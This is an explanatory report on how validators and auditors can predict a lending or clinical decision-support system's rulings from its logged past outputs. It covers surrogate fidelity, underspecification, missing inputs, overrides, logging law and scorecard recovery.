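# Predicting a decision-support system's rulings on new cases from its past outputs, in finance and medicine

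## What is being predicted, and what counts as a new case

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation on a case, such as a loan application or a hospital patient, for a person or institution to act on. Mortgage lenders use such systems to sort applications by risk, insurers to flag claims, and hospitals to warn prescribers that two drugs interact. The institutions usually keep a log of past cases, which records the inputs, the system's output and, ideally, the version of the software that produced it.

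Validators (the staff who check a bank's models), auditors and supervisors have reason to ask how far such a log lets them predict the same system's output on a new case, meaning any case that is not in the log. Many of them cannot inspect the system itself. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US banking agencies in April 2026, acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code, data or method behind a product it buys from a vendor. In that case, the log may be most of the evidence the bank has.

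### The ruling and the final decision

The target of prediction is the ruling, which is the system's output on one case before any person changes it. The final decision is what the institution does after its staff accept or override the ruling. The two often differ. In one Saudi hospital during 2020, physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, or 92.2% (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across the 23 studies in the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In a hospital where physicians override most alerts, a predictor fitted to final decisions would mostly pick up the physicians' habits.

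In the United States, the gap is partly a matter of law. Under the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

An override is also weak evidence that the ruling was wrong. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons physicians gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). In more than half of overrides, physicians therefore stated that they intended to follow the advice in some form.

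### Fidelity and accuracy

The usual way to predict rulings is to fit a surrogate, a second model that takes the system's inputs and tries to reproduce its outputs. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's output matches the system's. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the standard formula. For n cases, with system rulings yᵢ and surrogate outputs sᵢ,

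fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = sᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For numerical scores the same work uses one minus the average relative gap between the two outputs. Accuracy compares the system's output with the real outcome, such as default or disease. No real outcome appears anywhere in the fidelity formula.

An invented example shows how much a system's predictability can differ from its accuracy. A hospital sees 1,000 prescriptions that each contain a pair of drugs from an interaction list, and 100 of these would actually harm the patient. The hospital's first system alerts on every listed pair, so anyone with the list can predict all 1,000 rulings, but 900 of them are false alarms. Its replacement also uses the physician's free-text notes, which are not kept in the log. It alerts 110 times and catches 90 of the 100 harmful prescriptions, so it makes 30 errors (20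 false alarms and 10 missed harmful prescriptions). But a validator who has only the log cannot tell which 110 prescriptions will trigger an alert. The best available guess may be "no alert" every time, which has a fidelity of 89% but misses every alert. This is why some researchers, according to the systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), compute fidelity separately for each class of output when one class is much more common than the other.

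The distinction holds in real data too. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate's R² (the share of variation a model reproduces, where 1 is perfect) was 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The surrogate is therefore a good way to predict the network's outputs but a poor way to forecast medical costs.

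Bank validation mostly concerns accuracy. Outcomes analysis, as the Federal Reserve guidance calls it, compares a model's outputs with what later happened. It doesn't measure how predictable the outputs themselves are.

### The formal picture

A ruling can be written as g(X, u), where X is the inputs the log records, u is the inputs the system uses but the log omits, and g is the function that turns both into an output. The notation is adapted from Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*. In lending, u might be the applicant's cash reserves, and in the drug-alert example it is the physician's notes.

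The predictor has only X and past values of g(X, u). Suppose two applicants have identical entries in every recorded field, and the system approves one and refuses the other because their reserves differ. A surrogate that takes only X must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. The system looks erratic to the person studying the log, although it may be deterministic.

Some systems draw their answers at random from a range of possible ones. For these systems, g(X, u) is a probability distribution over rulings. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) uses the term rerun consistency for the probability that another run on the same input produces the same answer. If a system approves a given application on 70% of its runs, the best single guess is "approve", but that guess will be wrong on 30% of runs however long the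 log grows. It therefore makes more sense to predict the 70% probability of approval than a single ruling.

Finally, g itself may change. When a vendor replaces g₁ with a new version, g₂, the earlier log entries are evidence about g₁. How useful they are for predicting g₂'s rulings depends on what the vendor changed, which cannot be determined from the old rulings.

### Four kinds of system

A rule base is a set of if-then conditions written by people, such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income" or "alert if these two drugs appear on one order". The same inputs always give the same ruling. If the log records all of those inputs, a surrogate can reach a fidelity of 100%, or close to it, on the situations the log covers. But it cannot learn a dormant rule, one that no logged case has triggered. It also can't locate a threshold more precisely than the logged cases allow. If the log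 has an approval at 38% and a refusal at 43%, the cut-off is somewhere between the two.

A points-based scorecard sorts each input into bands, gives each band a number of points, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. The points for one input do not depend on the others, so with 12 inputs in five bands each, a predictor has only 60 point values to estimate, even though there are over 244 million possible combinations. If every band appears often enough in the log, it can therefore predict rulings on combinations the log does not contain. Errors are most common near the cut-off, where a small mistake in the points changes the ruling.

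A learned model gets its function from data. The two common types are boosted trees and neural networks. Boosted trees are a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. Once training stops, both normally return the same output for the same input. But the effect of one input can depend on several others at once, so 60 numbers are no longer enough, and a combination of inputs missing from the log is a real gap. For cases far from those the model was trained on, its output can depend on details of training that nobody chose with those cases in mind.

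A language model usually produces text by drawing one word fragment after another at random, so its ruling depends partly on chance. The wording and order of the documents are also inputs, and a log that reduces a loan file to a dozen fields moves most of the inputs from X into u. Many of these models print their reasoning before the answer. Levy and colleagues collect evidence against using this reasoning to predict the next ruling, since it often omits factors that shift the answer, such as a hint in the user's message.

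Real systems mix these kinds. The automated mortgage systems that Bhutta and colleagues describe, for instance, combine a statistical model of default with a set of eligibility rules. Supervisors also treat the kinds differently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, excludes from its definition of "model" any deterministic rule-based process with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also leaves generative AI out of scope, so of these kinds it covers only scorecards and conventional learned models.

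### Five grades of novelty

"New" covers everything from the next routine application to a patient unlike any the system has met. Five grades are worth keeping apart.

1. **A fresh case from the same population.** A salaried applicant applies next week for an ordinary loan, with figures like thousands in the log. An adult with pneumonia arrives on a ward that admits several such patients a day.
2. **A rare combination of familiar inputs.** An applicant has a high income, a recent missed payment and almost no deposit; the log holds plenty of people with each of these and very few with all of them. A patient is both pregnant and on dialysis.
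3. **A changed population.** A lender opens branches in a poorer region. A hospital takes over the emergency admissions of a neighbour that has closed, and its average patient becomes older and sicker. Statisticians call such a change in the mix of cases a distribution shift.
4. **A case of a new kind, or with a new input.** An applicant has no credit score. Fannie Mae's underwriting system, as Bhutta and colleagues list its factors, assesses cash flow only when no borrower on the loan has a score, so a log of scored borrowers never shows that part of it at work. On the clinical side, a system for adults meets its first child.
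5. **A familiar case met by a changed system.** The same Fannie Mae system took no account of rent payments in 2018 and 2019 and later began to, so an applicant with an unchanged file could get a different ruling. A vendor lowers the threshold of a sepsis alert overnight, and a chart identical to one from last month now triggers it.

The grade describes how a case relates to a particular log, so an applicant without a credit score is routine at a lender that specialises in such people. The grade does not determine the size of the error. A scorecard can make rare combinations easy to predict, as the arithmetic above suggests, and two shifts that look alike on paper can have very different effects. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and measured how well a linear surrogate matched it at both ends. Fidelity stayed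 at about 0.65 in the top tenth but fell to 0.289 in the bottom tenth. A linear surrogate is crude, as the 0.65 shows, but a validator could not have predicted from the size of the two shifts at which end fidelity would fall.

A case that is new only because the system has changed is hard to recognize, because the case itself looks ordinary and comparing its inputs with the logged inputs won't reveal the change.

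### Why past outputs cannot settle a case outside their support

The support of a log is the region of possible cases where it holds enough examples to learn from. Outside that region, the difficulty is logical, and more data of the same sort does not remove it. A toy example has a log of four loan rulings and two candidate rules. Rule A approves a loan if debt payments are below 40% of income. Rule B also requires the applicant to have at least two years of financial records.

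| Case | Debt payments, % of income | Years of records | System's ruling | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged 1 | 20 | 6 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Logged 2 | 35 | 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Logged 3 | 45 | 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Logged 4 | 55 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| New | 25 | 1 | Unknown | Approve | Refuse |

Both rules have a fidelity of 100% on the log, but they give different rulings for the new applicant. Another million logged cases would not help tell the rules apart if every case had two or more years of records. Choosing Rule A because it is simpler means guessing how the lender designed its system, and perhaps guessing poorly, since lenders have obvious reasons to care about short records.

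If a function fits the log, reversing its rulings in a region where the log has no cases produces another function that fits equally well. If ten types of applicant are missing from the log, and each could be either approved or refused, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions agree with every logged ruling. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses this idea to define "underspecification" as the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside it. Choosing among the functions that fit requires information from outside the log, such as a policy manual, knowledge that the system is a scorecard, or the system's ruling on a query, which is a case the tester submits to it.

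Something close to the two-rules table has occurred in practice. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions on every data point. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Their predictions could differ for an applicant whose gender and finances did not follow the usual pattern, and their past outputs would not show which model a lender was using.

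The best clinical evidence comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 15 neural networks, using three designs with five random starting points each, to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between networks. In two networks that differed only in their random starting point, these changes flipped different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

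These networks matched only in overall performance, whereas the match in the table is between the rulings themselves. But the result is more discouraging for prediction, because even someone with the entire training set and the system's exact design, which is far more than any log contains, could not have worked out which decisions would flip.

How much this matters for a given case can be partly measured. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict ratio as the share of models, among many of similar accuracy, that side with the minority on a case. It runs from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The same ratio can be calculated for a set of surrogates of similar fidelity. In an experiment on artificial data where half the cases should have split the models evenly, the ratio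 was far too low when calculated from 10,000 decision trees trained on the same sample. It was much closer when calculated from just 200 trees, each trained on a random resample of that sample. Agreement among surrogates fitted to a single log may therefore reflect the shared log more than the system, and resampling cannot add types of case that the log never had.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which deals with scores for the risk of reoffending, concludes, however, that disagreement among equally good models may be much milder than worst-case analysis implies, because many of them make largely the same predictions. Similarly, all 1,024 functions above are possible, but a sensible lender would have built only a few of them. The argument therefore limits what a log can prove, but how often a careful predictor will be wrong has to be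 measured.

### The running example

For example, a hypothetical lender has a log of 20,000 approve-or-refuse rulings, each with 12 recorded inputs. A validator fits a surrogate to the earliest 19,000 and keeps the latest 1,000 for a held-out test, meaning a test on logged cases not used in the fitting. Twenty of those 1,000 applicants are self-employed with under two years of records.

Those 20 make up 2% of the test. A surrogate that gets all 20 wrong and everyone else right has a fidelity of 98%, and so does one that gets only 20 salaried applicants wrong. The validator cannot distinguish the two surrogates by overall fidelity, but the difference matters if the lender now plans to advertise to people who have just started a business.

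## Checking what the log records and what it leaves out

The hypothetical lender's log holds 20,000 rulings with 12 inputs each, but the system may have used inputs that the log omits, and some "refuse" rulings may have come from a loan officer rather than the software. The validator needs to check for both problems before fitting a surrogate. A held-out test will not reveal them, because the test cases come from the same log. For example, if the log stores loan officers' decisions as "system output", a surrogate can score 98% by predicting those decisions rather than the system's.

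### Inputs the log lacks

The simplest check is to compare the log's fields with a list of the inputs the system uses. Vendors sometimes publish such a list while keeping the formula secret. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, does this for Desktop Underwriter, the most common automated system for assessing US home-loan applications. The list includes the borrower's liquid reserves, which are missing from the application data that lenders report to the government.

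Bhutta and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2025) used that data to study whether lenders discriminate by race. Their results also show how much missing inputs can matter to someone predicting a system's output. Since 2018 the data has included the applicant's credit score, debt payments as a share of income, and the loan's size relative to the property's value, along with the name and recommendation of any automated underwriting system used. The sample covers 8,975,213 applications from 2018 and 2019, all for 30-year fixed-rate loans. Each went through Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor or TOTAL, the scorecard of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures many loans with small down payments. The researchers treat every recommendation as a deterministic function g(X, u), where u again stands for the unrecorded inputs.

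The three systems may not use race or stand-ins for it, such as neighbourhood. Black applicants were 8.5 percentage points more likely than White applicants to get a negative recommendation. The gap fell to 1.5 points when the researchers compared applicants with similar recorded inputs. Because race cannot enter the systems' rule, g, Bhutta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to unrecorded inputs, u, which may include cash reserves.

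The unexplained gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, but their data could still be incomplete, because a small gap means only that the missing inputs roughly average out between these groups and White applicants. The R² of the regression behind these comparisons is a better guide to how much is missing. It was 0.357, and it rose only to 0.369 when the researchers replaced the main controls with a finer grid that also crossed income with the other inputs.

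In a regression of this type, R² equals the average predicted probability of a negative recommendation among applications that received one, minus the average among those that did not. The systems gave negative recommendations to about 6.4% of applications, so an R² of 0.357 means that the average predicted probability was about 40% for those applications and 4% for the rest. The recorded inputs clearly help predict the recommendations, but for many of the applications that received a negative one, the best guess would still have been "accept".

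Missing inputs may not explain all of the remaining variation. The regression fits one formula to several systems, so it cannot account for any differences in how they treat the same application. Among conventional loans within the size limits, Desktop Underwriter handled 71% and Loan Product Advisor 21%. But 0.357 overstates how much of the variation the recorded inputs explain, because the regression also has terms for the lender and for the county and month. The systems do not use neighbourhood as an input, so the county terms probably help because they are correlated with something unrecorded. The researchers also calculated the figure on the same applications they used to estimate the regression, which would probably fit new ones less well. The study does show that a log about 450 times as large as the hypothetical lender's can still leave most of the variation unexplained.

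A surrogate may also use proxies that the system does not. A surrogate for these race-blind systems would predict slightly better if it were given the applicant's race, because race carries some information about u. An auditor who examined that surrogate might wrongly conclude that the system uses race. Such proxies are also unreliable. For example, the link between race and reserves may be different in the next region where the lender opens a branch.

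### Inputs that changed after the ruling

Even if the log includes every field, the recorded values may differ from those the system received. Lenders check an applicant's documents after the first automated assessment, and Bhutta and colleagues use X* for inputs that this check may have revised. Income may turn out lower than the applicant stated, or an appraisal may value the property below the expected price.

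Suppose a system refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant states an income that puts the figure at 38%, and the system approves. Staff later find that the income is lower and overwrite the figure with 44%, so the log now shows an approval at 44%. Enough such rows will blur the cut-off in a surrogate trained on this log, and if most corrections reduce income, the apparent cut-off will also drift above 40%. Saving a copy of the inputs at the time of each ruling, and recording later corrections in separate fields, prevents this.

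A field with a familiar name can also leave out details that matter. The US data has one debt-to-income ratio, which covers all the borrower's debts, but some programmes, including FHA loans, also limit the ratio for the mortgage payment alone. The credit score may come from FICO or a competitor such as VantageScore, and the study groups them together. If a hospital system replaces a missing blood test result with a default value before calculating a risk score, the log should show both the blank and the default.

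### Scores and yes-or-no answers

Many systems calculate a score and compare it with a cut-off, but the log may keep only the resulting yes or no. The points-based scorecard described earlier, with 12 inputs and 60 point values, shows how much information this loses. It has only 49 independent unknowns, because adding ten points to every band of one input and subtracting ten from every band of another leaves all the totals unchanged.

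A logged score gives the validator an equation in which 12 point values add up to a known total, such as 612. With 49 suitably varied cases, the validator can solve the equations and calculate the total for any combination of bands, including combinations that never appear in the log. A logged "approve" shows only that the 12 values add up to at least the cut-off. Forty-nine such inequalities leave a wide range of point values possible, and most of the cases that would narrow the range are near the cut-off and may be rare.

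Scores also keep a log useful when the cut-off moves. If the lender raises it from 600 to 620, a validator who has the scores can work out the new ruling for every old case. Without the scores, the validator can't tell which old approvals fell between 600 and 619.

The US mortgage data contains no score. The underwriting system's recommendation combines an assessment of whether the risk is low enough with a check of whether the loan is eligible for the programme, for instance because it falls within the size limit. Bhutta and colleagues count a recommendation as a denial unless both results are positive. It is better for a surrogate to predict the two results separately, because eligibility follows fixed rules that can be inferred almost exactly from a good log, whereas the risk assessment comes from a statistical model.

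### The version behind each ruling

If the log does not record which version of the system gave each ruling, a surrogate will learn a mixture of versions. Suppose the hypothetical lender lowers its limit on debt payments from 40% to 36% of income after the first 15,000 of its 20,000 cases. The validator fits the surrogate to the earliest 19,000 cases, 4,000 of them decided under the new limit, and tests it on the latest 1,000. In the earlier cases, the system approved roughly 79% (15,000 of 19,000) of applicants who were between 36% and 40% and qualified in every other respect. The surrogate therefore predicts approval for all such applicants and is wrong about every one in the test cases. If they make up 6% of the test cases, the surrogate makes 60 errors, and its fidelity cannot exceed 94%.

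If the log had a version field, the validator could learn the new limit from the 4,000 newer cases, about 240 of which are in the affected band, and still use the older cases for the parts of the system that did not change.

The log should record cut-offs and local settings as well as the software release number, because the lender in this example might have changed the limit in a settings menu without a new release. Changes in how a system uses an input matter too. In 2018 and 2019, Desktop Underwriter used self-employment income as a factor, which Fannie Mae later replaced with the variability of income in general. An employee with irregular pay could therefore get a different recommendation from the later version. Where the log has no version field, dates are a partial substitute, provided the vendor can say when each change took effect.

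### Overrides and final decisions

A log should record the system's ruling and the final decision in separate fields. In the mortgage study, automated recommendations do not bind lenders, and the lender's underwriter makes the final decision. The underwriter may refuse an application that the system accepted if the lender has stricter standards or the applicant's income does not check out. The underwriter may also approve an application that the system turned down if, for example, the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment.

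Bhutta and colleagues report that lenders refused 6.9% of the applications that the systems accepted and 60.4% of those that the systems did not accept. Multiplying these percentages by the size of each group gives the following approximate counts.

| System's recommendation | Lender approved | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 7.79 million | 0.58 million |
| Not accept | 0.23 million | 0.35 million |

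Lenders' decisions are a poor substitute for the recommendations, even though the two disagree on only 9% of applications. More than 60% of the applications that lenders refused had a positive recommendation. Guessing "accept" every time would match the recommendations on about 94% of applications, compared with 91% for the lenders' decisions.

Final decisions therefore need their own predictor. The study writes the decision of lender i as

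hᵢ(X*, u, w, r) + e

where w is any factor the lender considers and the system does not, r is the applicant's race (which lenders may not legally use), and e is human error. Almost everything here differs from g(X, u). The inputs may have changed since the recommendation, there are more of them, and the same file may get a different answer from a different underwriter.

The function also varies by lender, as the subscript i indicates. The researchers measured a lender's strictness by its tendency to refuse White applicants with given recorded inputs, and the strictest and least strict thirds of lenders differed by 13 percentage points. Recommendations do not vary this way, because the underwriting systems are the same whichever lender submits the application. A validator can therefore pool several lenders' logs to predict recommendations, but a predictor of final decisions has to account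 for the lender. One sensible design predicts the ruling first and then how the particular institution responds to it.

In medicine the gap can be much wider. Physicians at the Saudi hospital described earlier overrode most drug-interaction alerts. If a log there showed only whether each prescription went ahead, anyone who read a completed prescription as "no alert" would be wrong about roughly nine in ten of the prescriptions that had triggered one. Override rates vary widely between hospitals, so a correction worked out at one might not suit another.

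### Missing rulings and cases that never reached the system

Sometimes a system gives no ruling because a field is blank or the case falls outside its rules. If the log omits these abstentions, a surrogate trained on it will answer yes or no in cases where the system would give no ruling.

The dropped cases are unlikely to be typical. Bhutta and colleagues had 9,760,460 otherwise suitable applications and dropped the 8% that had no recommendation from any of the three systems. They note that these applications were highly likely to be refused. An alert log can be even less representative. If it contains only prescriptions that triggered an alert, a surrogate cannot learn from it which prescriptions don't trigger one.

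The log also omits people who never reach the system. Before a borrower formally applies, a loan officer or a website typically checks their credit score and stated income, and may discourage them if these look weak. To see how often this happens, the researchers compared mortgage applications in mid-2020 with credit checks by mortgage lenders, and found far fewer applications per credit check among people with low scores. In hospitals, a risk score that needs a particular blood test exists only for patients whose doctor ordered the test.

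This form of selection differs from a well-known problem in credit scoring, where a lender that wants to predict default never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A surrogate does not need those outcomes, because it predicts the system's output, which is known for every logged case, including refusals. The missing cases are people who never received a ruling.

One result is thin support, since a log with few low-score applicants offers little to learn from about them. Selection can also mislead a surrogate about cases that look well covered. Let S = 1 mean that a case reached the system. The log shows

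P(approve | X, S = 1)

but predicting rulings for people who would previously have been screened out requires the same probability without the condition S = 1. The two are equal if the screening depends only on X. They can differ if it also depends on u.

Suppose a system approves applicants with a credit score of 640 only if they have enough cash reserves, and the log omits reserves. Half of the people with that score have enough, but loan officers look at bank statements and discourage most of the others from applying. As a result, 90% of the logged applicants with that score have enough reserves and are approved, and a surrogate that predicts "approve" for them is right 90% of the time. The lender then opens a website where anyone can apply, and the surrogate's fidelity for this group falls to 50%, although the system hasn't changed and the recorded inputs look the same as before. The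 validator could have foreseen this only with a record of how cases were selected, such as a field for the application channel.

### Repeated inputs

If two cases have identical recorded inputs but different rulings, either the log is missing something or the system's answers vary. A validator can find such cases by sorting the log on all its inputs. Suppose the log contains 500 pairs of cases with identical inputs, and in 40 of those pairs the system approved one application and refused the other. A surrogate that uses only these inputs must then be wrong about at least 40 of the 1,000 cases, one in each of those 40 pairs.

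The pairs also give a rough estimate of how often even the best surrogate would be wrong on new cases of the same sort. For any set of recorded inputs, let q be the probability of the less common ruling. The best possible guess is wrong with probability q, while two independent cases with those inputs get different rulings with probability 2q(1 − q). Since q is at most one half, it lies between half this disagreement rate and the full rate. Here 8% of pairs disagree, so, ignoring sampling error, the best surrogate should be wrong on 4% to 8% of new applications that resemble the pairs.

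When cases with the same recorded inputs receive different rulings, knowing whether they involve the same person helps to identify the cause. If staff submit one person's file twice on the same day, unrecorded inputs such as reserves have probably not changed, so a different ruling suggests a new version of the system or an element of chance, which is common in language models. Two different people with the same recorded inputs may differ in what the log omits. Rounding can also create false matches. For example, debt payments of 39.6% and 40.4% of income both become 40%, although they are on opposite sides of the limit.

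If every pair of identical rows has the same ruling, that is only weak evidence that the log records every input, because identical rows are most likely among ordinary applicants with comfortable finances, whom the system would approve whatever their reserves. A statistical test for missing inputs can detect more than a search for exact repeats.

### What the law requires institutions to keep

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring by the organisation that uses it. *Record-keeping*, a guide to this duty, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record.

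Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum list of what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The list includes the time of each use, the database searched, and the people who verified the result. It requires input data only for searches that led to a match, so a surrogate model trained on that minimum log would have no examples of a non-match. The Act sets no minimum list for credit or hospital systems, so it does not expressly require their logs to hold every input, the score or the system version.

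Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws may change the period, and financial institutions under EU governance rules keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires.

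Six months of logs is a short record for predicting rulings. If the hypothetical lender's 20,000 rulings came in evenly over two years, the last six months would hold only 5,000, with about 100 self-employed applicants who have under two years of records. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, according to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, and must give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. Years later, a supervisor might therefore have the documentation of how a system worked but none of its rulings.

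None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The second group included medical devices when the Act was passed in 2024. For some products in this group, the European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

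*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. Records of delegation and oversight would help to predict final decisions. The ordinary fields matter more for predicting the system's rulings, and a log that met the Act's requirements could still lack some of them.

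In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused credit applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Mortgage lenders must also report at least one reason to the government for every application they deny. They can choose from a standard list, which includes credit history, debt relative to income and insufficient cash, or state the reason in their own words.

A validator can learn more from a ruling with a stated reason than from the ruling alone. In the earlier example of two rules that fit the same log, Rule A depended only on debt payments, and Rule B also required two years of financial records. An applicant with high debts and one year of records fails both rules, but a refusal letter that cites the short records would be evidence for Rule B.

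Still, stated reasons are a poor substitute for a good log. They cover only refusals, and they name a factor without giving its threshold. In the mortgage data, they also explain the lender's decision, not the system's recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues found that "verification" and "incomplete application" accounted for a substantial share of the gaps in refusals between minority and White applicants that recorded inputs could not explain. Underwriters mostly deal with both after the system has given its recommendation. A lender that refuses for several reasons has to report only one, and the researchers could not check whether the reported reasons were true.

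## Building a predictor of the system's rulings from the log

How far a validator can predict beyond the logged cases depends on what they can assume about the system. If the vendor confirms that the product is a points-based scorecard, a few dozen well-chosen cases may be enough to predict its rulings on all others. If the validator knows only that the system never marks an applicant down for being stronger, they can deduce the rulings on some new cases from the log, but not on the rest. With no such knowledge, the validator has to fit a flexible surrogate and hope that the new cases resemble the old ones.

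### Recovering a scorecard

A linear score multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d

With d inputs, the formula has d + 1 unknowns, a weight for each input and a constant. Each logged score gives one equation, so d + 1 independent cases determine the formula exactly. The same count applies to the banded scorecard, with yes-or-no variables as the inputs. Each of its 12 original inputs has five bands and needs four of these variables, because the fifth band is the baseline. This gives 48 weights and a constant, or 49 unknowns.

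The four loan cases from the opening section can serve as an example with two inputs, if the log now also stores a score.

| Case | Debt payments, % of income | Years of records | Score | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged 1 | 20 | 6 | 650 | Approve |
| Logged 2 | 35 | 3 | 575 | Approve |
| Logged 3 | 45 | 8 | 560 | Refuse |
| Logged 4 | 55 | 2 | 490 | Refuse |
| New | 25 | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |

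Between cases 1 and 2, debt rises by 15 points, records fall by three years and the score falls by 75. Between cases 1 and 3, debt rises by 25 points, records rise by two years and the score falls by 90. Only one pair of weights fits both changes, −4 for each point of debt and +5 for each year of records, which makes the constant 700. Case 4 confirms this, because 700 − 4 × 55 + 5 × 2 is 490, the logged score. The new applicant's score is 700 − 100 + 5 = 605. The validator doesn't know the exact cut-off, but it must be above 560 and no higher than 575, so the system will approve the applicant.

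This works only if the cases are independent. If every logged applicant with ten more points of debt also had two fewer years of records, the validator could not tell which input had lowered the score.

This applicant's ruling was impossible to predict in the opening section because a rule requiring two years of records fitted the log as well as a rule based on debt alone. The linear formula gives an answer only because it assumes there is no records requirement. If the system refuses anyone with under two years of records, whatever their score, all four equations still hold but the prediction is wrong. Such a rule is realistic, since the mortgage systems described earlier also have eligibility rules.

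If the log has only the rulings, the validator cannot solve for the weights. But a linear score still implies a straight boundary, meaning a debt limit that changes steadily with years of records. Many such lines separate the two approvals from the two refusals. Assuming that longer records never lower the limit, it is between 35% and 45% for applicants with three to eight years of records. The range widens to 31% to 45% at one year and 35% to 69% at 20 years, because small differences in slope move the limit more at greater distances from the logged cases. The new applicant's debts, at 25%, are below the whole range, so the validator can still predict approval. If an applicant with the same short records had debts of 38%, they would fall within the range, and the validator could not predict the ruling from the log.

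*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a scoring rule could be recovered from stored scores on a much larger set of records. The researchers used a published scorecard that estimates, from the circumstances of a police stop, whether the person has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for signs of criminal activity and a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 New York stops from 2012 and fitted a surrogate to the scores, using 40 recorded inputs. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of zero. Because the researchers had calculated the scores themselves, the log was complete, which is rare for a log from a vendor's product.

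### Reasoning from precedent

A weaker assumption is that the system is monotone, meaning that an improvement in one input, with the others unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. A past refusal then predicts refusal for every new case that is at least as weak on all inputs, and a past approval predicts approval for every case at least as strong. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to data, using a formal model of precedent that the philosopher John Horty developed for case law.

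In the table above, the system refused an applicant with debts of 45% and eight years of records. A new applicant with debts of 50% and five years of records is weaker on both inputs, so the system must refuse again under any monotone rule. No precedent applies to the applicant with debts of 25% and one year of records, who has less debt than anyone the system refused but shorter records than anyone it approved. Monotonicity alone cannot settle this case, since the two rules in the opening section are both monotone and give different rulings on it.

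Van Woerkom and colleagues use the same construction to prove that, with some inputs, no finite log can settle every possible case. Their example is a system that rates the risk of reoffending from age and number of prior offences, with higher risk for younger people and for those with more offences. The log can't settle the case of someone who is older than every person logged as high-risk and has more offences than every person logged as low-risk. If neither input has an upper limit, such a person is possible for any finite log. In one of their datasets, capping the age scale at "100+" removed the problem, and adding a single case then allowed the log to settle every possible case.

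The more practical difficulty is the number of inputs. If two random cases have inputs that are independent and continuous, the first has a one-half chance of being at least as strong as the second on any one input, and a 2⁻ᵈ chance of being at least as strong on all d inputs. That is 1 in 4 for two inputs and 1 in 4,096 for 12. With 12 inputs, the hypothetical lender's log of 20,000 would contain, on average, about five applicants at least as strong as a new applicant on every input. But these would mostly be unusually strong applicants whom the system probably approved, and approving a stronger applicant doesn't show whether the system would approve a weaker one.

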